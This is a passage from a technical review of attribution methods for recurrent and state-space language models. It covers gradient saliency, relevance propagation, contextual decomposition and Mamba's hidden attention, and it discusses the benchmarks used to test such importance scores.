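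Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, call this fading "vanishing saliency". They drop the terms that involve recurrent weights, arguing that these vanish over many steps if the weight matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. They then multiply the forget gate at each step by the output gate and the slope of tanh. This exaggerates the fading, because the memory passes from cell to cell without going through the output gate, so along this route those two factors apply only once, at the end. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an output gate of 0.5, their formula keeps at most 45% of the gradient per step instead of 90%.

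Gradients also fade more in some units than in others. In the plural unit that Lakretz and colleagues found, the forget gate stays close to 1 between subject and verb, so a gradient can travel back through that unit from the verb to "boys" even when it fades in most others.

### Early, middle and late signals

Ismail and colleagues measured the bias on artificial data, where they knew which inputs were informative. Each example had 100 time steps, each with 100 features of random noise. They added 1 to a block of features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only the block distinguished the classes. The block covered roughly the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. The table shows classification accuracy, with the overlap between the saliency scores and the input in brackets.

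| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4% (0.000) | 98.6% (0.000) | 100% (0.019) |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7% (0.000) | 53.2% (0.000) | 100% (0.013) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9% (0.002) | 100% (0.001) | 100% (0.002) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100% (0.103) | 100% (0.124) | 100% (0.110) |

The result for the early block proves little about saliency because the LSTM classified these examples with roughly chance accuracy. It had not learned to use the block, so small gradients there were accurate. The middle block is a better test. The LSTM classified 98.6% of those examples correctly, which is impossible without using the block, yet the overlap was still zero.

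The overlap measure is flawed because it compares the saliency scores with the absolute values of the input, including the noise, so even a perfect map would score well below 1. The printed formula also depends on the size of the gradients, so a map with the right pattern but very small values scores close to zero. This may be why the LSTM with max pooling, which combines the states from all time steps, scored so low everywhere despite its accuracy.

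Ismail and colleagues propose input-cell attention as a remedy. At each step, the LSTM receives several weighted averages of all the inputs so far, with learned weights, instead of only the current input. The last step then has a direct connection to every input, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the whole chain of states. When they added this attention only to the last 10 steps, the gradients lasted longer but still faded eventually. However, the remedy changes the network being explained. With access to all its earlier inputs, the network no longer depends on a fixed-size state, so its gradients provide little evidence of how an ordinary LSTM handles early words.

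### Training a network to have cleaner gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, keep the architecture and change the training. For each example, they find the inputs with the lowest gradients and mask them. The network then has to classify the original correctly and give a similar output for the masked copy:

loss = L(f(X), y) + λ · KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃))

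Here X̃ is the masked copy, L is the usual classification loss, and KL measures how much the two output distributions differ. For text, they replaced each low-gradient word with the nearest high-gradient word before it, which kept the sentence the same length. They replaced 60–80% of the words, depending on the dataset.

The experiment was repeated with early, middle and late blocks, and this time the measure was how well the saliency ranking picked out the informative inputs. The ranking from an ordinary LSTM improved as the block moved later. After saliency-guided training, the block's position no longer made a difference.

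But a broader test on ten artificial datasets suggests that guided training doesn't solve the problem in general. The LSTMs were 99–100% accurate, so they must have used the informative inputs. Yet the plain gradient's precision was 0.113 below that of a random ranking after ordinary training and 0.119 below it after guided training. Guided training improved the precision of integrated gradients from 0.083 below random to 0.024 below.

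Guided training brought a modest improvement on text. In a bidirectional LSTM trained on film reviews, removing the words with the largest gradients lowered the probability of the predicted label by an average of 0.200 after ordinary training and 0.240 after guided training. Removing random words lowered it by 0.056. On a fact-checking task, guided training increased the drop only from 0.007 to 0.008.

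The method also risks making its own assumption true. If an early word has a small gradient only because the gradient faded, training masks that word and the network learns to manage without it. The gradient would then be more accurate because the network had stopped using the word.

### Forgotten words and saturated responses

A small gradient at an early word may mean that the network has forgotten the word, or that its response to the word has saturated, so that small changes to the input no longer affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1.

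The same ambiguity arises in recurrent networks. Suppose two networks each read a word with an input of 4, then 20 words with an input of 0. One network stores the input unchanged and keeps 70% of its state at each step. The other stores tanh(4), which is about 0.999, and keeps all of its state.

| Score for the first word | Network that forgets | Network that saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
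| Gradient times input | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.003 | 0.999 |
| Fall in output if zeroed | 0.003 | 0.999 |

The gradients are almost the same, but zeroing the word has about 300 times as much effect in the network that saturates. Integrated gradients also distinguish the two cases here, because their path crosses the steep part of tanh.

Gates can saturate too. A gate with value f has slope f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at f = 0.99. A word that pushes a forget gate to 0.99 may determine whether the network keeps what it has read, yet a tiny change to that word's embedding would barely affect the gate's value.

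Removing the word, or replacing it with another real word, can distinguish forgetting from saturation. In the sentence about the film, a researcher could change "hate" to "love" and see whether the label changes. Another test is to shrink the word's embedding gradually towards zero. The output stays flat throughout if the network has forgotten the word, but eventually changes if its response has saturated. When removing a word has no effect, another word may carry the same information, as in "these boys", so it's worth changing both before concluding that the network forgot.

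Ismail and colleagues (2019) applied a removal test to brain scans. They trained an LSTM to recognise which task a person was performing from a recording of the task followed by a rest period. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, but more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top 10% by gradient saliency came from that period. Removing these inputs lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest using the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%, so the LSTM relied on inputs that its own gradient saliency had ranked too low.

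### Gradients in state-space models

In state-space models, fading gradients often coincide with forgetting. Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit on influence in a single layer, which depends on the largest forget factor. If that factor is 0.999, up to 37% of the influence could remain after 1,000 words, so the theorem alone doesn't imply that a model forgets quickly. However, they also found that the gradient fell roughly exponentially with distance in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and during training. Since the bias exists before training, part of it must come from the design and the starting weights.

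They then tested whether the models could use distant text by hiding a statement in a long document and asking the models to retrieve it. The statement was false, so the models could not answer from general knowledge. Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end, while the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a Transformer, hardly depended on position. In a separate experiment, they fixed one coordinate of each state so that it never decayed. A two-layer Mamba trained to recall values from 256 key-value pairs improved from 36.0% to 56.4%. Decay had evidently made the model lose information as well as shrinking its gradients.

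In some recurrent designs, influence can fall more slowly than exponentially. In *Sessa* (2026), each output depends on a weighted average of all earlier outputs, and a word's influence can decay polynomially. For example, if the weights are equal and the model multiplies the average by 0.5, influence is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of distance, so a word four times as far back has about half the influence.

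*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) reports a strong recency bias in three Mamba models, but the evidence is weak. A word's score is the sum of the sizes of its gradients on all later outputs, with the gates held constant. In one model, the mean score was 282 for prompts with the critical information at the end and 254 for prompts with it at the beginning. These means cover every token in the prompt and the generated text, so they don't show that the critical words had more influence. The prompt words also scored higher than the generated words that followed, which is unsurprising because earlier words have more later outputs to add up. The printed algorithm also omits the step size from the term for writing to the state, although Mamba's update includes it.

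In Mamba, gradient times input also produces scores that do not add up to the model's output. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces this error to three parts of the architecture. The first is a gate that multiplies the output of the recurrence and depends on the same input. If the gate and the recurrence output both equal the input, an input of 3 gives a product of 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 18, twice the output. The other two are the input-dependent parameters of the recurrence and the curved activation function. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters trained on film reviews, the sum of the scores for a sentence was very different from the model's output. Treating the activation and recurrence parameters as constants during the backward pass, and halving the gradient through the final gate, removed most of the discrepancy.

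## Splitting a prediction into contributions from each word

Decomposition methods divide the output a network produced among the input words, usually so that the contributions add up to that output. In a recurrent network, this means following each word's contribution through every state update up to the prediction. Where the network adds numbers, each term can count as a separate contribution, but gates multiply numbers, and a product can be divided between its factors in many ways.

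Suppose a network reads "very good". The word "good" supplies a signal of 10, and a gate multiplies it by 0.8, so the output is 8. Without "very", the gate would multiply the signal by 0.5, so removing "very" lowers the output by 3. Removing "good" lowers it by 8. These effects add up to 11, so the output of 8 cannot be split between the two words in a way that matches both.

### Relevance propagation in LSTMs

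*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to LSTMs. The method takes the network's score for one class as the starting relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the embeddings. A word's score is the total relevance of its embedding dimensions.

If a unit's value z is a weighted sum of inputs zᵢ plus a bias, input i receives

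Rᵢ = (wᵢ · zᵢ / z) · R

where R is the unit's relevance and wᵢ is the weight. A unit with relevance 8 and contributions of 3 and 1 passes back 6 and 2. With contributions of 3 and −1, it passes back 12 and −4. The shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel, so the full formula adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero. The bias absorbs its own share, which means that the word scores add up only approximately to the class score. Dividing the bias's share among the inputs fixes this, but it worked slightly less well in tests.

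For a product of a gate g and a signal s, the rule is

R_g = 0 and R_s = R

so the signal gets everything. In the example, "good" scores 8 and "very" scores 0. Arras and colleagues reason that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined the size of the product and so how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. This explains why the gate's value affects the score of "good", but it is no reason to give nothing to the word that opened the gate. Crediting the signal alone is a choice, and *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) makes the same one.

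The rule has a milder effect in a real LSTM than in the example, because a word like "very" also writes to the memory and can receive relevance that way. Arras and colleagues tested the method on a bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had trained to classify film reviews. With "very negative" as the chosen class, "n't" had a positive score before "worth" or "funny" and a negative score before "waste" or "horrible". The network had apparently learned that negation reverses the next word's sentiment. But "n't" also had a negative score in "do n't waste your money", a very negative review, so it counted against the correct label.

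They compared these scores with squared gradients, which are never negative and so cannot distinguish words that support a class from words that oppose it. Deleting the words with the highest relevance lowered accuracy faster than deleting those with the largest squared gradients.

In sentences of at least 19 words, most of the relevance fell in the second half, except when the chosen class was "neutral". Arras and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers tend to put their verdict last. A bias towards recent words is an unlikely explanation, because the network reads in both directions and such a bias should favour both ends of the sentence equally.

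### A phrase and everything else

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which can score a whole phrase. It splits every output and memory cell of an LSTM into two parts:

hₜ = βₜ + γₜ

cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts contain everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. Multiplying the β part computed after the last word by the output layer's weights gives the phrase's score.

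To split a gate, the method must first write it as a sum of contributions from the current word, the two parts of the previous output, and the bias. The sigmoid and tanh functions are curved, so the effect of each term depends on which terms are already present. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average each term's effect over the possible orders, much as Shapley values do. For example, tanh(2 + 1) is 0.995. The 2 adds 0.964 if it comes first and 0.233 if it comes second, for an average of 0.599. The 1 gets the remaining 0.396. When one of the terms is a bias, they always put it first because this improved their results.

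Multiplying two such sums produces cross terms. Those that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias, go to β. Those that involve any other word go to γ, as does the product of two biases. In the example, the gate of 0.8 consists of 0.5 from the bias and 0.3 from "very". Multiplying by the signal gives

(0.5 + 0.3) × 10 = 5 + 3

The phrase "very good" gets the full score of 8. The word "good" scores 5, because the other 3 also depends on "very". The word "very" scores 0, because it has no signal of its own. Subtracting the two words' scores from the phrase's score leaves an interaction of 3.

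The two parts always add up to the real state, but β is not strictly independent of the other words. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because splitting it did not improve the results, so words outside the phrase can still change the phrase's score through that gate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) calls the decomposition an approximation because words interact nonlinearly, and adds that dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions is another source of error.

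### Testing for negation

Murdoch and colleagues used the interaction score to look for negation in an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.2% accuracy. They searched the training set, which includes human sentiment labels for individual phrases, for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with a negation followed by something positive or negative, such as "isn't a bad film" or "isn't very interesting". For each phrase, they subtracted the scores of the negation and the negated words from the score of the whole phrase.

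The interactions that made a phrase more positive were clearly separate from those that made it more negative, and both were large compared with interactions in other short phrases. When interactions were calculated by leaving words out instead, the two groups overlapped around zero.

Contextual decomposition also did well at finding phrases whose sentiment is opposite to that of the whole text. In "used to be my favorite", it gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one, while four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. In film reviews, the researchers looked for phrases that made up one to two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to it. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient multiplied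 by the word's embedding 0.61, leaving words out 0.58, and integrated gradients 0.33.

These comparisons rely on human labels, so they mainly measure plausibility. They also favour a method designed to score a phrase apart from its context. If the network treats "favorite" in "used to be my favorite" as a sign of a negative review, a negative score correctly describes the word's effect in that sentence. The negation test is more informative because it checks for a computation that an accurate network probably needs. But it checks only whether the interactions have the expected direction, so their sizes could still be wrong.

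### The default number

Jumelet and colleagues generalised contextual decomposition so that a researcher can choose which cross terms to credit to a phrase. They applied it to the English language model in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units, and used many of the same test sentences.

Splitting the forget and input gates produces 15 cross terms at each update. The original method counts five of them toward the phrase's contribution. Jumelet and colleagues argue that this loses relevant information. In "the boys near the car greet", the subject determines the form of the verb, but the words in between affect when the network uses that information. The researchers therefore also credit the phrase with its own signals when other words control the gate, as in relevance propagation for LSTMs. Under this rule, "good" in "very good" scores 8 instead of 5.

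They also calculated the contribution of the network's biases, which are learned in training and are the same for every sentence. The table shows how often the correct verb form scored higher when they counted only some of the contributions.

| Text before the verb | Full network (%) | Subject only (%) | Biases only (%) | Subject without biases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
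| the boys | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |
| the boys near Pat | 68.9 | 98.3 | 1.3 | 99.9 |

The biases alone favour a singular verb in almost every sentence, so they give nearly perfect accuracy for singular subjects and very low accuracy for plural ones. A plural subject contributes enough to override this default. In sentences like "the boys near Pat", counting only the subject's contribution raises accuracy from 68.9% to 98.3%, so the full network's mistakes there must come from other contributions. A singular subject has less influence, and counting only its contribution lowers accuracy from 100% to 73.3% for "the boy". The preference for a singular verb therefore normally comes partly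 from other contributions.

The default comes from the biases inside the LSTM. The output layer's own biases favour plural verbs on average, which were more common in the training text. Leaving out these output biases lowers the accuracy of the "biases only" calculation for "the boys" from 32.7% to 7.7%.

Some of these figures depend heavily on how the method splits a gate. Jumelet and colleagues originally put the bias first in every order, as Murdoch and colleagues did, and realised only after peer review how much this inflated the biases' share. With the bias first, the subject without biases gave the correct verb after "the boy" 7.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% when they averaged over all orders. The subject alone gave it 100% of the time with the bias first and 73.3% with averaging. The main conclusion still holds, because the biases alone favour the singular under both rules.

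All these percentages come from arithmetic on an ordinary run, and the network never ran on the subject alone, so they cannot show by themselves what it would do without the other words. The ablations in Italian networks are useful independent evidence, because those networks chose the singular verb in most cases after their most important number units were removed.

### The default gender

Either "he" or "she" can follow a phrase such as "The father likes the woman, because", so accuracy can't show whether the network links the pronoun to the right person. Jumelet and colleagues instead compared how much each noun contributed to "he" and to "she". They used 500 sentences for each combination of male and female nouns.

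Male nouns contributed more to "he" and female nouns more to "she". The full network preferred "he" in 100% of sentences with two men and 1.2% of sentences with two women. In sentences with one man and one woman, it slightly preferred the pronoun matching the subject's gender, although the object was closer to the pronoun.

The model defaulted to "he". The biases inside the LSTM favoured "he" in more than 90% of sentences of every kind. The output layer's bias was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", which multiplies the odds of "he" by about five. In sentences with two women, the subject's contribution plus the output layer's biases favoured "he" 77.2% of the time. Without those biases, the figure was 0.8%. The word for a woman therefore clearly favoured "she", but usually not strongly enough to outweigh these biases on its own.

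Job titles associated with women mostly didn't override the masculine default. With two such titles in the sentence, the full network still predicted "he" over "she" 84.6% of the time. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text, so the default gender is the more common one. The default number, however, is the less common one, so Jumelet and colleagues conclude that frequency alone doesn't determine the default. They report similar results for a second language model, but gender and number are only two cases, which is too few to show what does determine the default.

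### Mamba's hidden attention

Mamba's update is easier to split than an LSTM's, because it is linear once the gates are known. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the output of one channel at word t as a weighted sum of its inputs:

yₜ = Σₛ αₜₛ · xₛ

αₜₛ = Cₜ · (aₛ₊₁ · … · aₜ) · Δₛ · Bₛ

Here a is the forget factor exp(ΔA), and the other symbols are as in Mamba's update. The weights αₜₛ form a matrix like a Transformer's attention matrix, except that they can be negative and don't have to add up to one.

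Each channel has its own matrix. A small Mamba image model has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable Transformer has three attention heads. To get a single map, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over the channels, add the identity matrix to represent the path around each layer, and multiply the results across layers. The weights can be positive or negative, so some may cancel in the average.

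The formula treats the gates as fixed, although the words determine them. In a channel with A = −1 and B = C = 1, three words with step sizes of 0.5, 0.1 and 2 have weights of 0.06, 0.01 and 2 for the final output. If the third word's step size were 0.1, the weights would be 0.41, 0.09 and 0.1. The third word's larger step size nearly erases the first word's contribution, but this appears in the matrix only as a low weight for the first word. Like relevance propagation in LSTMs, hidden attention credits words for the signal they supply but not for controlling the gate.

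### Two rules in one Mamba layer

MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' version of relevance propagation for Mamba, assigns relevance only to the signal inside the recurrence, but splits it equally between the signal and the gate at the recurrence's output. In the example, an equal split gives 4 to "very" and 4 to "good".

They also tried crediting only the signal at this last gate. They compared the rules on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters trained on film reviews, using a deletion-based measure of faithfulness where higher is better. Splitting the credit equally scored 1.978 and crediting only the signal scored 1.577. Leaving the gate uncorrected, which counts its relevance twice, scored 1.721. Crediting only the signal was therefore less faithful than double counting, even though it makes the contributions add up correctly. The same was true on an image model.

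The rule for the recurrence mattered much more. Without it, the score on film reviews fell to 0.577.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used MambaLRP to look for long-range dependence. They had the model continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded the ten most relevant tokens for each prediction. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from much earlier. In one text, the model gave 1972 as an album's release date, and the most relevant tokens included dates from earlier in the text. This suggests that the model used those dates, though removing them and rerunning the model would be a stronger test.

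### Contributions from one token to another

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) measures how much each earlier token adds to a layer's output at a given position. Each contribution is a vector that includes the effects of the output gate and the layer's final weights. In the simplest version, the token's score is the length of this vector, which avoids averaging the weights of thousands of channels. The method again treats the output gate and the gates inside the recurrence as fixed.

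The main obstacle is the SiLU activation function. Before the recurrence, Mamba combines each token with the few before it in a short convolution, then applies SiLU to the sum. Because SiLU is nonlinear, applying it to each token's part and adding the results gives a different value. For example, SiLU(1 + 1) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply it to each part anyway, because this caused less error than the other approximations they tried. The average error still grew from 0.21 in the first third of a Mamba-2 model's 48 layers to 0.57 in the last third.

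Training the model further without SiLU eliminated this error and left its translation quality almost unchanged, at 83.3 compared with 83.4. But the exact scores then apply to a modified model, as with other remedies that involve retraining.

The LaTIM paper compared methods by fine-tuning Mamba models to translate and checking whether each translated word got its highest scores from the right source words. For German to English with a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, the alignment error rate was 0.46 for LaTIM and 0.84 for hidden attention, using the best layer for each. With all layers combined, MambaLRP did better than LaTIM, with 0.50 compared with 0.68. Choosing the best layer requires knowing the correct alignments, so the combined scores are more relevant to someone without them. People supplied those alignments, and a model might translate well while also drawing on other words.

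### Secant slopes

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores the same fixed response in two runs of a model. The first run uses the original prompt, and the second replaces each prompt token under study with an end-of-sequence token. The method then divides up the resulting change in the response's log-probability.

An ordinary gradient uses tangent slopes, which describe only very small changes. DeltaTrace uses the slope of a secant, the straight line between the function's values in the two runs:

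(f(a₁) − f(a₀)) / (a₁ − a₀)

where a₁ is the input in the original run and a₀ the input in the masked run. This solves the problem of saturation. Although tanh is nearly flat at an input of 4, its secant slope from 0 to 4 is 0.25, and multiplying it by the change of 4 recovers the full output of 0.999. Integrated gradients give the same answer for a single function but need many gradient calculations, while DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass.

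When both factors of a product change, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other:

g₁s₁ − g₀s₀ = ḡ · (s₁ − s₀) + s̄ · (g₁ − g₀)

where ḡ and s̄ are averages over the two runs. If masking "very good" lowers the gate from 0.8 to 0.5 and the signal from 10 to 0, the signal's share is 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 and the gate's share is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The table compares this with the other rules, assuming that "very" receives the gate's entire share.

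| Rule for the product | "very" | "good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 0 | 8 | – |
| Equal halves | 4 | 4 | – |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| DeltaTrace | 1.5 | 6.5 | – |

Every row adds up to 8, so the total can't show which rule is best. Sarpong and Commey list choices that studies should report, including the reference input and the rule for passing a quantity back through a network.

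DeltaTrace's rule is justified in this case because it gives "very" its Shapley value, which is the average of what the word adds over the two orders in which the words can be restored to the masked text. Restoring "very" before "good" adds nothing, because there is no signal yet to multiply, while restoring it after "good" adds 3, so the average is 1.5. In a whole network, however, DeltaTrace applies its rules to one operation at a time, so the final word scores are not generally Shapley values.

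### Results on a hybrid model

At each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5-9B shrinks its memory with one gate, looks up what the memory holds for the current key, and writes a correction towards the new value, scaled by a second gate. All of these quantities can differ between the original and masked runs. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the change among them twice, swapping the roles of the two runs, and average the results. Both gates receive a share, so a word can get credit for clearing the memory, which hidden attention and relevance propagation in LSTMs don't allow.

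The comparison of DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, another method from 2026, covered 13 tasks with 1,243 examples in total. The table shows five of them. "Evidence found" is the percentage of the annotated evidence that is among the highest-scoring tokens, with a fixed limit on how much of the text can count as highest-scoring. For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it is the percentage of examples in which the method found every supporting fact. The deletion score is how much of the response's probability remains as the top-ranked tokens are masked, so lower is better.

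| Task | Evidence found, FlashTrace (%) | Evidence found, DeltaTrace (%) | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 52.92 | 71.94 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Look up 8 keys | 10.72 | 14.63 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Follow 10 variable assignments | 81.90 | 94.23 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA | 58.33 | 95.83 | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Mathematics problems | – | – | 0.378 | 0.264 |

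DeltaTrace found more evidence than the other method on all 11 tasks with annotations. Its deletion score was better on nine of the 13 tasks but worse on all three that involved looking up several keys. With eight keys, both methods missed most of the evidence.

The deletion test probably favours DeltaTrace because it masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses for its second run. The test therefore starts and ends with the two texts that DeltaTrace compares. A prompt full of these tokens is also unlike normal text, which may cause part of the change in probability. The HotpotQA result is more convincing because the evidence annotations don't depend on the masking token, although they record what people consider necessary for the answer, which may not be what the model used. DeltaTrace's advantage on HotpotQA was smaller on Qwen3-8B, a Transformer that Liang and colleagues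 tested with more competing methods. DeltaTrace found every supporting fact in 85.42% of examples, compared with 87.50% for a version of relevance propagation for Transformers.

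## Testing importance scores against known answers

Neither the masking test nor the human annotations used to evaluate DeltaTrace can establish a word's true importance. Some researchers have therefore built tests in which they know at least part of the answer, because they inserted the decisive words themselves or because grammar limits which words should matter. Different methods do best on different tests, even when all the tests use LSTMs.

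### Planted words and spliced documents

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created training data in which some of the words that determined the label were known in advance. They enlarged three datasets by 20% each: two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. The added texts contained made-up words that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single made-up word determines the label. In a harder version, that word counts only if another made-up word is also present. In a third version, the order of two made-up words determines the label.

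They trained a bidirectional LSTM and BERT on each mixture and checked that the networks had learned the rule. On texts with planted words, the LSTMs were at least 99.8% accurate, while networks trained only on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed.

A method's precision is the share of its top-ranked words that are planted, counting only the top word for the single-word rule and the top two for the others. Gradient times input always ranked a single planted word first in the LSTM, but its precision for pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.92. Ranking words by the length of their gradient vector gave a precision of about 0.5 for pairs. In the toxic comments, this ranking typically put one planted word near the top and the other much lower. For one kind of pair, the lower-ranked word was 26th on average.

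The accuracy check is weaker for pairs than for single words. Every text in the planted test set contains the complete pair, so a network that ignored the context word would also be 100% accurate. Bastings and colleagues discouraged networks from ignoring it by adding single planted words to ordinary texts, where they did not affect the label. Removing the context word and seeing whether the prediction changes would test this directly. If a network did ignore the context word, a method that found only the other word would be correct.

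Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested importance scores without planting words. They trained networks to classify newsgroup posts by topic and Yelp reviews by sentiment, then shuffled the sentences of the test documents and joined them ten at a time. If a network labels one of these hybrid documents "electronics", the word with the highest importance score should come from an electronics post. They used a GRU, an LSTM, a convolutional network and two quasi-recurrent networks, whose gates depend only on a few neighbouring words.

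For the LSTM on newsgroup posts, a random word came from the right topic 22% of the time. Words picked using gradient length did so 25% of the time, compared with 59% for gradient times input and 79% for relevance propagation. A method that Poerner and colleagues introduced did best, at 83%. It runs the network on 3,000 random fragments of one to six words and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from the words in each fragment.

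Deleting one word at a time found the right topic in 54% of cases, and deleting seven neighbouring words at a time raised this to 77%. A post usually contains several words that reveal its topic, so losing one of them may change little.

A word's origin is only a rough guide to its importance, since a positive review can contain a negative sentence. With only two possible labels, choosing a word at random scored 70% on the Yelp reviews. Human annotation can also miss words that matter to a network. The annotator did not mark the surname "Kolstad" as relevant, but 11 of its 13 occurrences in the newsgroup corpus are in electronics posts, so a network may well treat it as a sign of electronics.

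### Subtraction with a one-unit LSTM

Arithmetic tasks give more exact known answers for importance scores. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit on sequences of numbers, two of which were marked by being in a different input coordinate. They trained 50 LSTMs to add the two marked numbers and 50 to subtract the second from the first. The trained networks were almost exactly right, so in subtraction the first marked number should get its own value as its score, the second minus its value, and all the others zero.

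Four methods were nearly perfect on addition: gradient times input, zeroing, contextual decomposition, and relevance propagation with the rule that assigns relevance only to the signal. When relevance propagation instead split relevance equally between gate and signal, only 54% of it went to the two numbers that mattered.

On subtraction, only gradient times input and the signal-only rule stayed accurate, assigning 98% and 99% of the total score to the right numbers. Contextual decomposition fell to 49% and zeroing to 25%. The order of the inputs doesn't matter for addition, but for subtraction the LSTM has to use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make contextual decomposition inaccurate. They think zeroing fails because the network was trained only on inputs with two numbers and doesn't work properly when one is missing.

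If they are right, the zeroing scores correctly measure how the output changes when a number is removed, but are a poor guide to how the network subtracts. The success of the signal-only rule is also specific to this setting, since an equal split was more faithful at Mamba's output gate. The correct output here is a linear function of the two numbers, which suits gradient times input. Arras and colleagues regard the task as a minimum requirement, and passing it does not show that a method will work on language.

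### Grammar as the answer

Poerner and colleagues also trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. When the prediction was correct, an importance method should have ranked the subject first. Relevance propagation and zeroing out one word at a time both did so in 86% of sentences. The fragment method did so in 67%, barely better than always choosing the word right before the verb (66%). Its fragments contain at most six words, so they cannot reveal longer dependencies.

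Explaining errors was harder. When the LSTM predicted the wrong number, the top-ranked word should at least have been a noun with that number. Relevance propagation ranked such a noun first in 52% of these cases, compared with 91% when the prediction was right.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested saliency methods on three language models: a three-layer LSTM, a four-layer quasi-recurrent network and a 16-layer Transformer. When a language model predicts "vote" after "At the polling station people", the prediction depends on the meaning of "polling station" as well as on the plural "people". To isolate grammar, Ding and Koehn replaced the output layer with a small classifier that predicts only singular or plural, or, for pronouns, masculine or feminine. A method passes if at least one noun with the predicted number or gender scores higher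 than every noun with the opposite number or gender.

On constructed sentences like "the consultant that loves the parents", gradient times input passed 30% of the time for the LSTM, while guessing would pass 50% of the time. Integrated gradients passed 89% of the time, and SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, passed 95%. On passages of several hundred words, SmoothGrad fell to 80% for the LSTM but reached 96% for the Transformer. Ding and Koehn suspect that the LSTM's gradients fade over such distances.

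They also checked whether scores stay the same when they should. Replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy", for example, should not change which positions matter. For the LSTM on the constructed number sentences, the correlation between scores before and after such replacements was about 0.7 for integrated gradients and 0.5 for SmoothGrad, even though SmoothGrad best matched the grammar. They then trained an LSTM with one layer fewer to imitate the original. The correlation between the two networks' scores was not above 0.55 for any method on any dataset.

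Neither check settles which scores are faithful. A score based only on a word's position would pass the substitution test perfectly, and the smaller network may reach the same predictions in a different way.

The grammar tests have a more basic weakness, which is that a network may not be using the noun that grammatically controls the verb. In an example from Ding and Koehn, a small Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". All three methods gave the highest score to "recovery", although the subject is "fact". The methods may have been wrong, or the network may have used "recovery" and been right by luck. A network could also use a word that isn't a noun, such as "few" in "few if any events in history are", which is a good sign of a plural verb.

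These tests therefore measure plausibility unless other evidence shows that the network uses the subject. A simple check is to change the subject from singular to plural and see whether the predicted verb changes. The English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied would be especially good for comparing methods, because its gates and memory cells show where it stores the subject's number.

### The rankings side by side

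The table compares the methods on LSTMs only. The column for planted pairs averages six results, from three datasets and two kinds of pair. The subtraction column gives the share of the total score assigned to the two relevant numbers. The last column comes from Arras and colleagues' word-removal test on film reviews. Higher is better in every column, but the figures are comparable only within a column.

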